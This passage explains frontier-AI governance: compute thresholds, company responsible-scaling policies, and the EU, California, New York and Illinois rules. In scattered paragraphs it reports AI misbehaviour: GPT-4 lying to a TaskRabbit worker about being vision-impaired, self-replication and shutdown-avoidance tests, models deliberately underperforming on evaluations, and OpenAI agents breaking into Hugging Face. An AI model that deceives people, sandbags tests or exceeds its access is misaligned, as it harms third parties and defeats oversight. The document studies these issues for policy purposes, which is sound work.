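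A crude measure is acceptable when mistakes are easy to correct. If crossing a threshold only means that a company must notify the government and test its model, including a harmless model imposes a fairly small burden. The test results can then determine which safeguards the model needs. Heim and Koessler would allow some precautions from the start, such as protecting the model from theft, as long as the company can drop them if the model turns out to be safe.

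Other laws use simple measures in this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a fuller risk assessment only if it does. The EU imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there, without first proving that any particular platform is harmful.

Some critics of compute thresholds treat them as limits on training. Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist, objected to limits on "how much math you're allowed to do", and asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of 10^26 FLOP. Under the executive order, a company could train that model as long as it reported doing so. His objection would be much stronger against a law that banned training above a threshold or required a licence for it.

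Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the more basic criticism in a July 2024 paper that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a very crude proxy, but think she overlooked its value as a filter. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, called it "sort of the best thing we have".

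Testing a model's capabilities directly gives more information about risk than measuring its training compute, but it makes a poor first filter. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, and no test can prove that a model lacks an ability. Developers could also choose tests that favor their models, or a model could deliberately underperform.

Another candidate is effective compute, which adjusts the raw count for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same performance from a quarter of the operations, a run using it counts as four times its raw compute. But the size of the adjustment depends on which performance measure people choose, and they can calculate it only after training. Heim and Koessler thought effective compute was more useful to companies, which have the data to calculate it, than to regulators.

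### Below, at or above the frontier

The level of the threshold determines what a regulator can learn from it. Heim and Koessler considered three positions, with ranges that reflect the models of mid-2024:

- **Above the frontier, at 10^26 to 10^27.** The rule covers only models larger than any so far, whose abilities are the hardest to predict. Few companies have to comply, but the rule could miss a dangerous model that already exists.
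- **At the frontier, at 10^25 to 10^26.** The rule also covers the best current models. A government can check companies' claims that these models are safe, and make sure that every leading developer tests for danger.
- **Below the frontier, at 10^24 to 10^25.** This gives the widest margin of safety in case people have underestimated older models. It also burdens the most developers, many of them with harmless models, and gives regulators far more reports to check.

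The US order set its threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, and the EU set its threshold at 10^25. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the US threshold. One model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially passed the EU threshold, and outside estimates placed several others above it, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

Regulators also have to allow for improvements after pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite research suggesting that fine-tuning, better prompts and similar techniques can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute would. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP might therefore perform like an unimproved one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. They recommend judging the finished product when choosing a threshold, and perhaps lowering the threshold about tenfold to allow for techniques not yet invented.

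Compute makes less sense as a filter for specialised models. The US order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether this would work. Specialised biology tools need roughly a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models, so many more groups can build them. Data quality also has a larger effect on what they can do.

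### Weaknesses people foresaw in 2023

Anderljung and colleagues expected better algorithms to undermine any fixed threshold, because models below it would become more capable. The white paper suggested using a formula to lower the threshold over time, based on the efficiency gains shown by new models' benchmark results, much as US laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation.

It would be hard to agree on how fast the threshold should fall. Bas cites estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of language performance every 5 to 13 months. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, three years at the slower rate would lower the threshold to about 1.5 × 10^25. The faster rate would lower it to about 7 × 10^23, low enough to include a model the size of Llama 2. A falling threshold also covers smaller and poorer developers, whom the exemption was meant to protect.

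A regulator might also raise a threshold if testing shows that models of a certain size are safe, or if society gets better at defending itself. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that moves automatically with the largest existing model, for example by staying ten times below it. The white paper's safety standards include a similar idea, that developers should avoid large jumps in capability. A regulator could define a jump as a multiple of the compute used for the largest model known to be safe. If the multiple were four and that model had used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit would be 8 × 10^25 FLOP, before any adjustment for better algorithms.

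Whether to lower or raise the threshold depends on the disputed meaning of "frontier". A risk-based definition favors lowering it as algorithms improve, so that it keeps covering the same level of ability, while a relative definition favors raising it as the largest models grow. A fixed threshold fits both definitions less well over time.

The AI Act requires the Commission to update its threshold when necessary to reflect developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler suspect that the mention of hardware reflects a misunderstanding, because cheaper chips let more companies afford 10^25 FLOP but don't change what a model trained with that much compute can do. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update by April 2026.

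With open models, a developer can cross the threshold without being rich enough to comply. Suppose a company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and another developer downloads it and adds 2 × 10^25. The total is above 10^26, but the second developer has paid for less than a fifth of it. The white paper's minimal requirements for open models were meant to solve this problem.

Toner and Fist were more concerned about deliberate avoidance. US financial institutions have to report transactions above $10,000, and many people avoid this by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. If crossing a compute threshold brought strict duties, they expected developers to find equally creative ways of counting. A company might describe one long training run as two shorter ones, or use a large model to write training text for a new model and leave that compute out of the total. Heim and Koessler's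 point that less compute makes a worse model doesn't address this problem, because the company would use just as much compute and report less of it.

Toner and Fist described two ways to combine compute with the other criteria from their workshops. A law could set a very high compute threshold and use the other criteria to add models below it, or it could start with a broad category and let companies exempt themselves by showing that they behave responsibly. The EU's compromise text had elements of both. Regulators could designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing a systemic risk, and a developer whose model was above that threshold could argue that it posed no such risk.

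The final AI Act also makes splitting harder by counting compute cumulatively. Its introductory text includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data as well as pre-training. Heim and Koessler would have counted only pre-training. They noted that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and that developers who adapt the same model many times would have to measure again each time. Their rule would be simpler to apply, but it would give developers a reason to shift more training into the uncounted stages.

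## How did companies turn the idea into safety thresholds?

Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a policy built on capability thresholds. Each policy describes dangerous abilities, such as giving substantial help with making a biological weapon, and commits the company to stronger safeguards once a model has one of them. The approach has produced some safeguards, but it has proved hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop if its safeguards were not ready.

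### From exam scores to possible harm

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card about the model's risks. More than 50 outside experts had tried to get dangerous help from the model in fields including cybersecurity and biological weapons. OpenAI compared GPT-4 with what people could already find using a search engine. It concluded that access to the model was not enough to build a weapon but could save someone research time, because GPT-4 could find obscure public information and explain it to a non-expert.

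The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and found it ineffective at these tasks. During one test, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC tested early versions of the model without fine-tuning them for these tasks, so a determined user of the finished model might have got further.

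A test for misuse has to compare people who have the model with people who don't, and someone has to decide how much extra help the model gives is too much.

Two months later, Shevlane and colleagues proposed making such tests a routine part of developing a model and using the results to decide whether to train it, whether to release it and how closely to guard it. They distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a model could do, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it tends to use its abilities for harm. The TaskRabbit episode was relevant to both, since GPT-4 could deceive the worker and did so.

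Researchers soon had many more tests of this kind. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, describes how Phuong and colleagues tested Google's Gemini models in 2024 for persuasion and deception, hacking, spreading without human help, reasoning about themselves, and knowledge of weapons. It also cites later research in which 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate themselves. That research used a different set-up from ARC's, so comparing the two results can't measure progress precisely. *ANCHOR* adds that most of these studies examine one ability at a time, in situations the researchers invented.

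### How a capability threshold works

Companies turned such tests into rules through their policies. Anthropic credits ARC with the original idea and describes its own rules as "if-then": if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company will not release it or train more powerful models until certain safeguards are in place.

Writing a rule like this takes four steps. The lower of the two weapons thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) illustrates them.

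1. **Name the ability.** The threshold is about help with chemical and biological weapons of kinds that already exist.
2. **Describe the level that matters.** A model reaches it if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and to use it.
3. **Test for it, with a margin.** The company should find out before a model reaches the level, not afterwards.
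4. **Require safeguards.** Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate programs that check questions and answers and block dangerous ones. Trusted users can get exemptions. The company also pays outsiders to find ways round the classifiers, and protects the model's weights from theft.

The margin is necessary because models keep improving between tests, and testers may miss some of what a model can do. Anthropic's first policy used a sixfold buffer, measured in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). Suppose a model with 1 unit of effective compute falls just below the warning level. The buffer was meant to ensure that no model would become dangerous below 6 units. Anthropic also repeated its tests each time effective compute grew fourfold, so the next test would come at 4 units, early enough to give warning before 6.

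In October 2024 Anthropic dropped its fixed sixfold buffer because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Instead, its staff had to make a case that each model was far enough from the threshold. This approach is more flexible and probably a more honest reflection of what anyone knew, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a fixed number.

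The higher weapons threshold covers new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom only a few hundred exist. The baseline is what the team could have done with the best AI models of 2023. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the lower threshold as reached but not the higher one.

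### The first three policies

The first versions had the same basic structure but differed in their details:

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Levels | AI Safety Levels (ASL), from ASL-1 upwards | Low, medium, high, critical | Critical Capability Levels |
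| Main dangers | Catastrophic misuse, autonomy | Hacking, weapons, persuasion, autonomy | Hacking, biological weapons, autonomy, automated AI research |
| New tests when effective compute grows | 4 times | 2 times | 6 times |
| If safeguards are not enough | Pause scaling or delay release | No release at high, no further development at critical | Put work on hold or take extra precautions |

Anthropic modelled its levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. It acknowledged in its 2023 policy that the comparison fails at the top of the scale. Unlike the highest biosafety levels, which cover existing germs, the highest AI levels covered systems that nobody had built. Anthropic therefore left the later levels largely undefined and compared the process to "building the airplane while flying it".

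OpenAI graded each danger separately, once before safeguards and once after. A model that scored high for hacking could still be released if safeguards brought the score down to medium. The rule therefore depended on how well OpenAI could measure both the model and its safeguards. DeepMind's framework was at first more of a plan, which the company intended to put into practice by early 2025.

### The Seoul commitments

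Other companies took up the practice in May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul that followed the one at Bletchley Park. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Meta, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Their central promise was to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (quoted in Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). The companies also agreed to publish their policies before the next summit, in France, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

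The promise left companies to decide most of what their thresholds would contain. They could define a threshold by a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, its safeguards or the setting in which people would use it. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise while tolerating very different levels of danger.

The summit also dropped the word "today's" from the UK's definition of frontier AI, which then covered models that match or exceed "the most advanced models". Koessler and colleagues take the change to mean that the frontier moves as models improve, which the old wording had left unclear.

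### Compute, capability and risk

Koessler and colleagues, all then at GovAI, distinguish three kinds of threshold and give each a different job.

A **compute threshold** is a first filter. It should decide which models get a closer look, not which ones a company may release.

A **capability threshold** is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards. It indicates potential harm better than compute does, but it doesn't measure who wants to misuse the model or how well society has prepared.

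A **risk threshold** directly sets how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be. Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

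An invented example shows how a risk threshold could work for AI, and why it is difficult. Suppose a company decides that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by more than 0.01 percentage points. It estimates that 500 people a year would try to use the model for this, and that the model would raise each person's chance of success from one in a million to one in 100,000:

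500 × (0.00001 − 0.000001) = 0.0045, or 0.45 percentage points

That is 45 times the limit. If safeguards stopped 99% of these people from getting help, the increase would be 0.0045 points, and the company could release the model. But if 5,000 people tried instead of 500, the increase would be 0.045 points even with those safeguards, well over the limit. Nobody has good data for any of these numbers.

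Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and that a company with a risk limit to meet has a reason to produce low ones. They still see several advantages in setting a limit. A company that sets one in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. It also stays free to choose its safeguards, and it can compare different dangers. With capability thresholds alone, a company might accept ten times as much expected harm from hacking as from biological threats without noticing.

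Koessler and colleagues proposed using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out how a model could lead to harm, and then find the level of ability at which the risk would become too high. It would rely mainly on the capability threshold for day-to-day decisions. The researchers found that companies in 2024 were doing only part of this. The companies asked whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe but mostly did not estimate how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict. The researchers also thought that regulators had a better claim than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

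### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic pledged to stop scaling or delay releases whenever its ability to build larger models outpaced its ability to make them safe. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a company statement on its safety policies, called this pledge perhaps the most notable part of the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained a public commitment of this kind, but Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, did not.

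Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post that also listed the policy's successes. Its staff had developed better classifiers because of the policy, and in May 2025 the company had activated its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set designed mainly to counter chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months of the first one.

The thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than Anthropic expected. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this didn't establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. The company introduced the safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty made it hard to persuade governments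 and competitors to act.

Anthropic gave two further reasons. It said that politicians had become more interested in competition and growth than in safety rules, and that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels. RAND, a research institute, had described a security standard meant to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model, and called it "currently not possible".

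These reasons rest on an argument about competition. If one careful company pauses while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development and the careful company loses its influence. This could well be true in a particular case, but every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The original policy was meant to counter this problem by encouraging companies to compete on safety. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any company's safety promises worthless.

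Version 3.0 still allowed pauses. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve a model "highly capable" enough to automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that its risks are contained. Both situations depend on what competitors are doing in private, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell.

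Anthropic can also delay a model even when it isn't required to. In November 2026, it postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay.

### Which thresholds have models reached?

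In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical, the top level of its cybersecurity scale. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The designation required stronger safeguards but did not prevent OpenAI from releasing Astra.

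*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework, and that its new monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 November, described one safety review before a model can move from research to staff use and another before public release. OpenAI had also begun to require safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring them makes the process less dependent on a single test result.

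Anthropic's most recent declaration is about automated AI research. The worry is that AI could speed up its own development so much that safety work, and everyone else, would fall behind. The July 2026 policy gives two ways to meet this threshold. Either models become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress becomes twice as fast, with automation plausibly accounting for much of the increase and even greater acceleration seeming likely to follow.

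"Twice as fast" means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the speed, one year's gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace of progress, because research also depends on other things, such as computing power.

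*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US financial regulators on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. This rule makes sense because, as Zinner points out, by the time faster progress shows up in benchmark results, the research behind it is already finished.

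Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. The declaration leaves it unclear whether this requirement applies yet if the company as a whole has met the threshold but no existing model has.

### Who checks the companies?

The main objection to these policies is that each company writes its own thresholds, tests its own models and can revise the rules when a model gets close to a threshold. Critics can cite Anthropic's revisions. Under its first policy, the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously, similar to what ARC had tested in GPT-4, was a reason for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic made it a "checkpoint" that only led to more testing, because it had decided that the ability did not justify stricter safeguards at the level it had first considered.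 The company also revised its thresholds for new weapons and for automated research before it issued its *Risk Report* in August 2026.

A company can have good reasons to revise its thresholds. The 2023 policy was partly guesswork, and a threshold that no longer matches any plausible danger wastes effort that could go into preventing a real one. Anthropic publishes its changes with reasons, so readers can judge them. But a company that expects to lose money from a delay is badly placed to decide whether its revision corrects a mistake or evades a rule.

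One answer is to use outside evaluators. METR, which measures models by the length of task they can complete, got access to Anthropic's private data and interviewed its staff. In August, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the company's private figures that it was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

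Part of the disagreement is about how to read the policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the threshold had probably been crossed, based on her own reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's wording. The threshold is imprecise, since careful people with so much information can disagree about it.

METR's access also came with conditions. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help other developers go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported. That is a real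 drawback of openness, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's.

California, New York and the EU have begun to require developers of frontier models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Outsiders can then compare a company's conduct with its framework, but this is less useful if the framework is weak. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objected that the company had written a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on how it uses models internally.

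The developer still makes the final decision, even if it invites an outside evaluator or has a duty to publish. Amodei has proposed going further. Under his plan, as Mathur describes it, companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and regulators could block its training or release if they found the risk unacceptable.

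## Which laws use the term, and what do they require?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that define a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU regulates a similar class under a different name, starting at 10^25 floating-point operations. The US federal government briefly had a reporting rule with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and has relied on voluntary arrangements since dropping it. These laws mostly require developers to test models and disclose the results, and none requires a licence to train or release a model.

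### The "dual-use foundation model"

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, used the term "dual-use foundation model". According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), such a model:

- trains on broad data, generally with self-supervision
- has at least tens of billions of parameters
- works across a wide range of contexts
- performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or "could be easily modified" to do so.

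The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. These closely match three of the four dangers that Anderljung and colleagues had listed in July. The order's examples did not include the fourth, disinformation. Safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition, so a model that refused to discuss weapons could still meet it.

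The order required the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not they had judged it dangerous. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners also had to report computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in less than twelve days.

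A company above the threshold had to tell the government about its current and planned training, who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and the results of its red-team tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. It set no standard that a model had to meet, so a company could report alarming test results and still release the model.

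President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could end the duty without a vote in Congress because it came from an executive order, not a statute. State laws still use the order's threshold, however. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the Illinois threshold matches the one in Biden's order, and California and New York use the same figure.

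### The EU's "systemic risk"

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies its strictest rules for models to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) says must match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act keeps this relative test from the 2023 compromise text. It describes systemic risk as a risk specific to these capabilities, whose serious effects on matters such as public health, safety or fundamental rights can spread widely.

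Article 51 adds a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The Act therefore combines performance, danger and size, the three meanings people gave to "frontier" in 2023.

A provider, the Act's word for the company responsible for a model, can try to rebut the presumption:

1. It notifies the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it.
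2. With the notification, it can submit evidence that this model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, despite its training compute.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. If it rejects it, the model stays in the class, and the provider has to wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission accepts actual or forecast benchmark results as evidence that a model does not match the most advanced ones. For example, a company that trained a model inefficiently with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could make this argument if the model performed far below the current leaders. The company would bear the burden of proof and would have to treat the model as covered in the meantime.

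The guidelines also fill two gaps in the Act. As a rule of thumb, they treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. They also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. A company adapting a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would become a provider if it used more than 10^25 FLOP to do so.

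Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open models are exempt from some of these duties if the models pose no systemic risk. A provider of a model with systemic risk must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against theft and attack.

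These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2025.

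### Why California's first bill failed

The 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further than any state law that followed. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, and some expensive modifications of them. Developers would have needed a written safety protocol, the ability to shut a model down completely, and a yearly outside audit. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty attack. For a violation that led to death, injury or damage, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation.

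Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether people used a system in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, yet applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model.

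The first objection is to thresholds based on size, and it would apply to nearly every law in this field. The second comes from the view that rules should depend on use, an approach Anderljung and colleagues had criticised a year earlier. Newsom also asked a group of experts for advice, which led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

### SB 53

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers then in force in the United States.

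The statute, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model, in the usual sense of that term, trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for good answers). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one whose annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, was over $500 million in the previous calendar year.

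Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", although the definition of a frontier model does not mention danger. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The risk must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The risk does not count if the model only repeats information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

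Some duties apply to every frontier developer, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. Before or when it releases a new model, each must publish a short transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report a serious danger.

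A large frontier developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, with capability thresholds that it sets itself, and summarise its risk assessments and their results in the transparency report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using its models internally. A developer that fails to follow its own framework is liable for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore have allowed Anthropic to withdraw its promise to pause, but only with a public justification.

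Critical safety incidents are defined narrowly. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury. Nobody was reported hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in could still have counted if the agents had deceived OpenAI to evade its controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

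SB 53 does not meet Newsom's first objection to SB 1047. It has the same compute threshold, and its strictest duties cover fewer companies. The legislature acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in the future and require another law. SB 53 is less burdensome than SB 1047, however, because it has no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, no shutdown requirement and no compulsory audit.

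The industry was still divided over the bill. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded support from Anthropic and from labour and civil society groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless the legislature amended it.

### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced most of the Act's text with text from California's law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

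The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's law almost word for word in its definitions and most of its duties, but it is stricter in several ways. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and its framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each risk. A violation after the first can cost up to $3 million. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and can add reporting requirements by regulation, without another vote in the legislature.

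New York also comes closest to a registration system. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. The statement lists contacts and, for a private company, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The developer also pays a share of the office's costs. Filing differs from getting a licence because the Act sets no safety test for accepting the statement.

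### Illinois

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. At the signing, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had "so far been unwilling", the Daily Herald reported. The definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* are again nearly identical. The drafters seem to have copied a mistake from New York's law. Both laws penalize operating a "large frontier model" without a disclosure statement, but they never define that term and define only "large frontier developer".

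Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls Illinois the first state to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

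The term "safety audit" slightly overstates what the Act requires. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law and assesses its internal controls, but doesn't have to test a model. A company with weak thresholds could therefore pass by following them. The audit still goes beyond California's law, under which the public has to rely mainly on the developer's own account of whether it followed its framework.

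### The four laws compared

Of the four laws in the table, only the EU's and California's were in force in December 2026. "Basic report" means the short transparency report, and the revenue figures include affiliates.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Foundation models above 10^26 operations | Same as California | Same as California |
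| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million a year for the heaviest duties | Same as California | Same as California |
| Duties for every developer of a covered model | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model | Basic report, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Basic report, incident reports | Basic report, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
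| Extra duties for large developers | None | Published framework, risk summaries, regular reports on internal use | California's, plus a disclosure statement every two years | California's, plus a yearly disclosure statement and a yearly audit |
| Time to report an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
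| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |

For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum penalty is $600 million in the EU, but only $3 million for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois. The states' penalties can add up over many violations, but the publicity matters more than the money to a company this size.

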